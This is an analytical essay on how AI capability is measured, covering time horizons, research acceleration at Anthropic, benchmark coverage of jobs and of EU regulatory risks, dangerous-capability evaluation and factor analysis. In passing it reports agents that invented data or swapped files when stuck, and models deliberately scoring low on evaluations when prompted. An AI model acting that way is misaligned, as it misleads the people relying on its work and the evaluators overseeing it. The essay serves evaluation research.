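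Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR also advises against reading much into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

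### Running out of long tasks

By April 2026, the horizon had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That is nearly four doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about a year, although METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

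The problem is that too few tasks are long enough for the best models to fail. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Suppose a model is tested on ten 8-hour tasks and nothing longer, and β is again 0.7. If it solves nine of them, the curve gives a horizon of about 70 hours. If it solves eight, the estimate drops to about 32 hours, so a single task changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

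Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing three people on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours, and METR averages only the successful attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in METR's November 2026 update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

One way round the shortage is to estimate horizons from the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. But applying this rule to the newest models extends it beyond the range METR could test.

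*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, and some from real research being messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier work. Whatever the cause, a horizon calculated from the ECI is a poor estimate of the length of project a company could hand over to an AI.

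### Is progress at Anthropic speeding up?

METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

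Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The 95% interval therefore leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the choice of analysis.

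The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would lower its models' scores relative to theirs on public tests.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate of progress. That explanation is much harder to defend when unreleased internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public leaderboards could therefore miss a change in pace until months after it began.

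METR's comparison period started in March 2024, about when Epoch's data show an earlier acceleration, so the new speed-up would come on top of that one. If both estimates are right, the current pace is about 3.6 times that of the early 2020s, though the two indices use different data.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The index can't establish this because it measures only how fast scores rise, not why they rise. METR drew on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. I think the acceleration on such tasks is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the 1.9 figure suggests.

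### A measure with no questions to run out of

Some researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

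Loss avoids some problems with benchmarks because it needs no answer key or human baseline, and it can keep falling as long as models get better at predicting text. Kaplan (2026), in Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

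oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet its AECI score is 12 points below o3's. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses, while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 140.

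Companies can also change their loss figures by adjusting how they train a model or how they format the text used to measure loss. Each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A limit based on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Anthropic plans to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. The measure of general capability still depends on benchmarks, and therefore on which kinds of work those benchmarks test.

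## How much of human work the tests cover

A composite index can't reflect work that its benchmarks leave out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with jobs in the United States. Together, the benchmarks touch 56.5% of fields of work and 85.4% of work skills. But a field counts as touched if even one task matches it, and nearly half of all the matches are in computing and mathematics.

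### From a test task to a job

The comparison relies on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. O*NET sorts occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and lists the tasks each occupation involves. It also lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information. Wang and colleagues call these activities skills.

The researchers gave GPT-5 the instructions for a benchmark task, along with both lists, and asked it to pick every entry that applied. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the example "implement bubble sort", which means writing a simple program that puts a list in order:

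1. The model matches the task to an O*NET entry about writing, updating and maintaining computer programs.
2. That entry belongs to a programming occupation, which is in the computer and mathematical family, so that family gains one example.
3. The model also matches the task to the skill "working with computers", which gains one example too.

Other tasks are more ambiguous. "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because of the work involved. The model can assign a task to several families, and it did so for 77% of tasks.

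To save money, the researchers mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks. They drew tasks from each benchmark until new ones added little coverage, and most large benchmarks contributed about 300. The three largest contain two-thirds of all tasks but supplied only 14% of the sample. The results therefore describe the range of benchmarks better than the full pool of tasks. This is reasonable because having more tasks doesn't by itself make a benchmark more influential.

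Human annotators agreed with the model's choices about 90% of the time. The paper gives two descriptions of this check, one with two annotators and 90 tasks, and the other with three annotators and 20 tasks from each benchmark. In the second, the annotators graded the model's answers instead of mapping the tasks themselves, which may have made agreement more likely.

### What the coverage figures count

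Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories that at least one task matches:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories with at least one matching task}}{\text{all categories}}$$

The 56.5% is 13 of the 23 job families, and the 85.4% is 35 of the 41 skills. The results for individual benchmarks support this reading, since all 43 job-family figures are multiples of 1/23 and 40 of the 43 skill figures are multiples of 1/41. The other three skill figures fit multiples of 1/9, probably because the researchers used O*NET's nine broader groups of skills for those benchmarks, so those three figures aren't comparable with the rest.

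The 56.5% figure shows only that the benchmarks reach 13 very broad families. The DeepLearning.AI article wrongly describes it as a share of "work activities". For that to be true, the benchmarks would have to reach about 3,300 of the 5,806 task descriptions in O*NET that involve computers.

A benchmark can touch several job families with only a few tasks. BEHAVIOR-1K's 50 household chores for simulated robots touch nine, while the programming problems in SWE-bench touch three. The analysis included only nine tasks from the Remote Labor Index, and they touch five families. Nine tasks are too few to judge how well a system can do five kinds of job.

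Skill coverage is high partly because many O*NET skills can be used in either digital or physical work. An agent that looks up a price online is getting information, and so is a mechanic who listens to an engine. The skill counts as covered if a benchmark includes the first task, even if none includes anything like the second.

Many of the tasks that cover a field are also short. The researchers divided agents' work into steps and counted them to measure complexity. Filling in and checking a tax form with calculated credits took 12 steps. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. A field can therefore count as covered even if the tests include none of its longer tasks.

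### Where the tests are concentrated

The number of examples in a field is a better guide than coverage to how thoroughly the benchmarks test that field. The table compares five job families, using employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The first two shares of examples are the article's counts divided by the paper's total of 19,179. That total exceeds the number of sampled tasks, apparently because a task that matches several families is counted once in each.

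| Job family | Share of test examples | Share of US employment | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | about 45% | 3.4% | – |
| Office and administrative support | about 17% | 11.4% | – |
| Management | 1.4% | 7.2% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 1.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 0.8% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of employment, more than twice the official 3.4%. The DeepLearning.AI article reports 5.2 million workers in the field, which fits the official figure. The researchers describe the 7.6% as a share of total employment, but it may be a share of digital work only, which they also calculated. Computing's share of the tests is 6 times its share of employment by their figure and about 13 times by the official one, so the mismatch is probably larger than they report.

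Management's share of the tests is also uncertain. The paper gives 1.4%, while the article counts 676 management examples, or 3.5% of the total. Both figures are less than half of management's share of employment.

Legal work makes up a small share of the tests partly because it is a small field. The larger problem is that its 0.3% share amounts to only about 58 examples. Even if they all came from one test and ran through one harness, a 50% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 13 points. Mapping errors could account for all 58 if about 10% of the 19,179 matches are wrong and 3% of those errors fell in the legal family.

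These figures cover only benchmarks in which an agent works through several steps, so they exclude, for example, the professional law questions in MMLU. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older, single-step tests already cover parts of many neglected fields. The gap in law is therefore in tests of whether AI can complete legal work, and it may be much smaller in tests of legal knowledge.

The 88% for management probably overstates how much of a manager's job an agent could do. The researchers calculated it by having a Claude model label every job task as digital or physical. Neither label fits tasks such as calming an angry employee or persuading a supplier to wait for payment.

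The tests also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues stress that these represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, but both skills are at least as important as the average. The calculation divides employment among 41 skills according to their importance, so the average skill gets only 2.4%. The stronger evidence of a gap is that the tests have few examples of interacting with others, which is part of most jobs.

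### GDPval, the broadest single test

GDPval covers more than any other benchmark in the study, with 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%) and 24 of the 41 skills (58.5%). The other 42 benchmarks together add only two families. GAIA, a test for general assistants, also covers 11 families, but only 11 skills.

OpenAI built *GDPval* by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This produced 44 occupations with 30 tasks each, or 1,320 tasks in total. Of these, 220 are public, five per occupation, and Wang and colleagues used this public set for their analysis.

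Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, and the average task takes an expert seven hours. In one task, the model plays an audio technician for a touring band. The model has to draw a one-page stage plan showing the microphones, amplifiers and monitor speakers for five musicians, and number the connections in a specified order.

The instructions for that task explain what each musician wants to hear and where the drummer's speaker should go, whereas a real technician might have to ask the band. Epoch AI describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified tasks", and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. The test also leaves out work that requires specialised company software, conversations with other people or knowledge that workers rarely write down.

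GDPval's 44 occupations are only about 5% of the 831 in the wage data it uses. It includes a few occupations from each of nearly half the job families, so a good overall score is weak evidence of how well a system would do in the occupations the benchmark leaves out.

To grade the public tasks, professionals in each task's occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. In the main experiment, each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three people graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

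The best model at first was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work was at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score slightly above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55%.

A score of 84.9% leaves little room for improvement, but Patwardhan and colleagues argue that GDPval has no upper limit because stronger models could replace the human experts as the standard. Artificial Analysis has similarly compared models with each other and given them Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

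In late November 2026, the broadest test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1,866 and Claude Fable 5.2 sixth with 1,830. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two models are effectively tied. But on the Remote Labor Index, a narrower test, Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many projects as Opus 5.5.

The current ratings don't show how far ahead of people the models are, because the scale's fixed point is now an AI model. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that an earlier version rated human experts at about 1,000 and GPT-5.5 at 1,531. That lead implies GPT-5.5 would beat the experts about 95% of the time, compared with OpenAI's figure of 84.9% for wins and ties together. Artificial Analysis used AI judges and its own harness, and either could explain the difference. This gap is a reason for caution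 about claims of superhuman office work that rest on AI judges alone.

### Whether tests should follow employment

The number of people in a field is an imperfect guide to how much researchers should test it. For example, about 8.8% of US workers prepare or serve food, but a software agent can't cook. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the tests with total wages. The gap in management looks larger by this measure, because managers earn about $1,326 billion a year in total, compared with $564 billion for computing and mathematical workers.

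Another option is to ask workers what they would like AI to do. JobBench, a University of Washington benchmark, uses tasks that professionals want to hand over, according to ACTION, a research group whose members built it. Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* describes the survey database that these preferences come from. This approach suits developers who want to build useful tools, but it is less suited to forecasting job losses, since employers may automate work that their staff would rather keep.

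None of these guides determines how many tasks a field needs. A score on 300 legal tasks is about as precise as a score on 300 office tasks, although far more people work in offices. If the tests matched employment, law would get only 0.8% of the examples, or about 150, spread over dozens of benchmarks. A better goal is to give every important field enough realistic tasks for a reliable score. The case for more legal and management tests doesn't depend on exact employment shares.

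### Whether programming skill carries over

The focus on programming would matter less if AI systems that were better at programming were also better at everything else. The DeepLearning.AI article calls software engineering "an incubator" for other uses of agents, and Wang and colleagues accept that software can speed up many kinds of work.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), gives partial support. It compared 48 human workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even designing a logo or a web page, which people mostly did by eye. They finished at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less. But their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data or swapped in a different file when they couldn't read the one they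 had. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the quality gap is probably out of date.

Newer results are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 40% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and gained about 90 points on a test of long office projects. But its rating on the GDPval tasks fell by about 45 points. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have put less work into each document.

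These results show that a large gain on a technical test doesn't guarantee a gain on a particular kind of office work, even though programming ability clearly helps with other work. The only way to know whether a system has improved at that office work is to test it on that work directly. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra, although it included other tests of professional work.

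### Why easily checked tasks dominate

Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour programming because its instructions are clear and its results are easy to check. They infer this from the pattern of the tests, without direct evidence of the designers' motives, but the difference in grading time makes it plausible. A computer can run a program's tests in minutes, while grading one model on GDPval takes about a working year. OpenAI's automated grader is much cheaper, but it agreed with human experts only 66% of the time.

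Researchers thus have good reasons to start with checkable tasks, although automatic checks can be wrong too, as the faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro showed. The larger problem is that checkable tasks are also easy to train on, so models tend to improve fastest on the kinds of work that benchmarks test most. Even if every score is accurate, an average across such benchmarks probably overstates how quickly AI is improving at work in general.

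Some newer tests cover fields that Wang and colleagues found neglected. Artificial Analysis now runs one that involves architectural drawings and engineering schematics, and another with 120 legal tasks from the company Harvey. Three judges mark each piece of work in the legal test against a list of criteria, and a single serious fabrication reduces the score to zero. The 120 tasks are about twice the number of legal examples in the sample of 43 benchmarks, but they span 24 areas of law, an average of five tasks each.

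## How much of what regulators ask about the tests cover

Governments need to measure coverage against a list of risks as well as a list of jobs. A set of tests could include every occupation and still not check whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The most detailed official list of risks is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how developers can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared that list with six popular benchmarks and found no questions on several of the capabilities that worry regulators most. This is probably true of the six benchmarks, but it doesn't describe AI testing as a whole.

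### What the Code asks developers to evaluate

The Code is voluntary. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

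The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

To help developers find these and other risks, the Code lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as operating autonomously or evading human oversight, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as inventing facts or discriminating. They need different tests because a capability test should push the model to do its best, while a propensity test should show how it behaves without being pushed.

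Prandi and colleagues describe the entries as things that developers "must" evaluate, but the final Code treats them as possible sources of risk for developers to consider and doesn't require a test for each one. The researchers also worked with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, apparently from an earlier draft. The final Code adds capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights, and it splits misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into two entries.

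The Code also requires evaluations to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a benchmark cannot provide. Its list of acceptable methods includes question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. A developer that used only fixed question sets would fall short of the Code even if its questions covered all 24 entries.

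Benchmarks matter most in a rule that lets developers skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A much more capable model could meet that condition on a saturated benchmark, because both models would already score near the maximum. However, the Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which arguably excludes saturated ones, and the developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

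### Sorting 194,955 questions

Prandi and colleagues chose six benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, Humanity's Last Exam, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and BBQ (social stereotypes). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to tag each of the 194,955 questions with every capability and propensity the question tested.

To check Gemini's tags, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, both good results, but it missed about a quarter of the capabilities the experts marked.

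The check also can't show how well Gemini recognises rare categories. Gemini found only 17 questions on CBRN capabilities in the whole collection. At that rate, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the experts probably never saw one.

The two most common tags were propensities. On average across the six benchmarks, weighting each benchmark equally, 61.6% of questions concerned hallucination, which means stating false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The counts in the paper show that these are shares of all questions, although the abstract describes them as shares of "regulatory-relevant questions". The hallucination share ranged from 7% on BBQ to 93% on TruthfulQA. A question can have both tags, so the two averages can't be added.

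No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automating AI research. There were also none about two propensities, colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them. The benchmarks therefore cover 17 of the 22 categories (77%) if one question is enough to count, and 12 if a category needs at least 100.

Many of the tags are generous. A factual question in MMLU counts as a test of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement, although the model may simply not know the answer. Most of the 9,502 questions tagged as testing multiple modalities, such as images and audio, contain only text. They include geometry problems that describe a diagram in words.

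One set of tags looks like a mistake. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, even though the exam consists of difficult academic questions. It marked the same number as testing hallucination, which suggests that it applied the two tags together.

### MMLU's extra questions

More than half of the collection probably doesn't belong in it. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, but Hendrycks and colleagues collected only 15,908 when they created the test. The other 99,792 almost certainly come from the auxiliary training set that comes with MMLU. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which describes experiments with MMLU, reports that this set has about 90,000 questions, many of them from other benchmarks. Developers don't include these auxiliary questions in MMLU scores.

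This error can have only a fairly limited effect on the average for hallucination, because MMLU is one of six equally weighted benchmarks. The average would fall from 61.6% to 48.9% if none of the real MMLU questions concerned hallucination, and rise to 65.5% if all of them did. The figures of zero can't change, because removing questions can't raise them.

The raw totals change much more. MMLU supplied 88,648 of about 106,700 hallucination tags, but the real test could supply at most 15,908, which would reduce the hallucination total to no more than about 34,000. Discriminatory bias, with more than 54,000 questions from BBQ alone, would then become the largest category.

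The counts for dangerous capabilities could fall almost to zero. The table compares Prandi and colleagues' coverage of the four main risks with the number of questions on the capabilities most central to each. For loss of control, those capabilities are autonomy, self-reasoning and the three capabilities with no questions. The correct count is between the last two columns, because some of the tagged MMLU questions may be from the real test.

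| Risk | Coverage reported | Questions on central capabilities | The same without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 | 397 |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 17 | 1 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 16 | 12 |

The 88.2% coverage figure for harmful manipulation is misleading. It adds up every question on hallucination, bias, multiple modalities, misalignment and manipulation, and counts questions with several tags more than once. Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive, so manipulation is also poorly covered. A regulator who relied on the 88.2% would miss this gap.

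### What the six benchmarks leave out

Prandi and colleagues started with 23 benchmarks that five large developers had used, kept five, and added Humanity's Last Exam. They excluded programming tests such as SWE-bench because they considered them of little relevance to safety. But the Code lists autonomy, tool use and automated AI research, and an agent that repairs software over many steps uses at least the first two. Excluding these tests partly explains the low counts for autonomy (5 questions) and tool use (191).

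They also left out SecureBio, a biology test that the paper's own table shows OpenAI and Anthropic using, and dedicated hacking tests, which have saturated quickly. The paper's claim that the field lacks "any standardized method" to detect automated AI research or self-replication is therefore too strong.

The researchers defend their approach by saying they wanted to examine the benchmarks that companies most often disclose, since the public can't use confidential tests to hold a company to account. Their reasoning and the evidence support a narrower conclusion, that good scores on well-known general benchmarks provide almost no information about three of the four main risks and little about the fourth.

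As with occupations, a topic's share of questions is a poor guide to what is missing, because even 1,000 excellent cybersecurity tasks would make up only about 0.5% of the collection. No number of multiple-choice questions can show whether an agent could copy itself to another computer, which has to be tested by letting the agent try in a controlled environment.

### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

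Developers fill much of the gap with their own evaluations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied sets thresholds for capabilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. Each developer commits to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold. If it is, the developer must protect the model better against theft and add safeguards to the version people can use.

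Governments also run such tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute includes results on agents that attempt simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, two of the areas in which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Because the tasks are simplified, an agent that succeeds at one stage of replication in a test environment might still fail against real security.

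The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that completes a task in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The higher figure is more relevant if a malicious user could try repeatedly and recognise a success. The Code requires developers to match the elicitation skills of likely attackers, with methods such as extra computing time, tools and further training.

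The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement. It considers whether their published evaluations describe such methods, which outsiders need to know to interpret a low score. A model could also score low deliberately. The AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes do this when researchers prompt them to, and the Code calls for developers to minimise the risk of it during evaluations.

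Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes expert judgement, because thresholds describe harm in the world and tests measure success on safer substitute tasks. Internal data and interviews, like those behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, can address questions that no benchmark covers, but they are hard for outsiders to check.

Under the Code, developers send the EU's AI Office the results of all relevant evaluations, how they scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Regulators could therefore know more than public benchmarks show, though the public can't tell how much more.

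### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a valid test of a model's knowledge doesn't show whether the model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models were the leading ones of mid-2025, with their safety filters for dangerous requests turned off.

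Participants worked alone in a supervised laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together represented skills needed to work with viruses. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

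These results don't show that AI was useless. The researchers sized the trial for expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the main result ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

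AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

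The trial also suggests why benchmark scores can overstate how much AI helps novices. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, although the heaviest users may have been those who were struggling.

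The AI Security Institute's conclusion sounds more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that some barriers restricting risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". The two findings are compatible, because help with the early steps of a task would erode a barrier even if few novices completed the task.

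Trials like this can't replace routine tests. Participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight-week trial ended. The results appeared six months later, and models have improved greatly since. The Code suggests that 20 working days, about half the length of the trial, is enough for most evaluations. The best use of an occasional trial is to find out which quicker tests predict how much a model really helps people, so that developers can run those tests on every new model.

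### Tests of social impact

Developers give less attention to social harms than to abilities. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources. It looked for results on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. Anka Reuel, one of the lead authors, also helped to draft the EU Code.

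Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Independent researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. They alone produced 211 of the 248 later sources.

Prandi and colleagues counted tens of thousands of bias questions, but nearly all of them are in BBQ, and a benchmark provides evidence about a model only if someone runs it and reports the score. In their review of five major developers, all five used MMLU, while only OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ. For bias, the problem is less that there are too few questions than that too few developers use them, though BBQ covers only nine characteristics, such as race and gender, and mostly from a Western perspective.

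No question set can cover some other subjects. Outside researchers can test a model for bias if they have access to it, but only the developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what its infrastructure cost or how its content moderators were treated. Developers told Reuel and colleagues that such disclosures are a low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. The Code adds only limited pressure. It mentions privacy, discrimination and the environment as examples of risks to consider, but not among the four that developers must always assess.

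## How many separate abilities tests need to cover

Gaps in coverage matter less if scores on existing tests predict performance on the abilities they leave out. A model that scores higher than other models in mathematics usually scores higher in programming and general knowledge too. If that pattern held for every ability, a few good tests would be enough to estimate how well a model does legal work, even though agent benchmarks include very little of it.

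The pattern is strong, but it describes only the tests that researchers have already run. It also comes from comparing models with one another, and it does not hold when the comparison includes people.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, explained this pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) points out that applying the method to AI uses only the mathematics and doesn't assume that models think like people.

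Here are some invented scores for five models on four tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| D | 60% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| E | 70% | 50% | 70% | 10% |

Leave out clock reading for now.

1. Put the other three tests on a common scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The total variance is then 3.
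2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 0.8 for mathematics and programming, and 0.9 for law with either of them.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models. The best weights here are almost equal, so the sum is close to a plain average.
4. Divide the variance of that sum by the total. With weights whose squares add up to 1, the result is 2.73 / 3, or 91%.

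One number per model therefore captures 91% of the variation on three tests. When every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, there is a shortcut:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

With three tests and an average correlation of 0.87, this also gives 91%. Three completely unrelated tests would still give 33%, so that is the baseline for judging the 91%. Strictly speaking, these steps are principal component analysis, whereas factor analysis also sets aside the part of each test's variation that no other test shares.

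Suppose we add a fourth test, clock reading, which only model C can do at all well. Its correlation with each of the other tests is exactly zero. The first factor's share drops from 91% to 68%, and clock reading becomes a second factor with 25%, although the models are the same as before. A factor analysis can't reveal an ability that none of its tests measure, so the first three tests gave no sign that C could read clocks.

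### How much one factor explains

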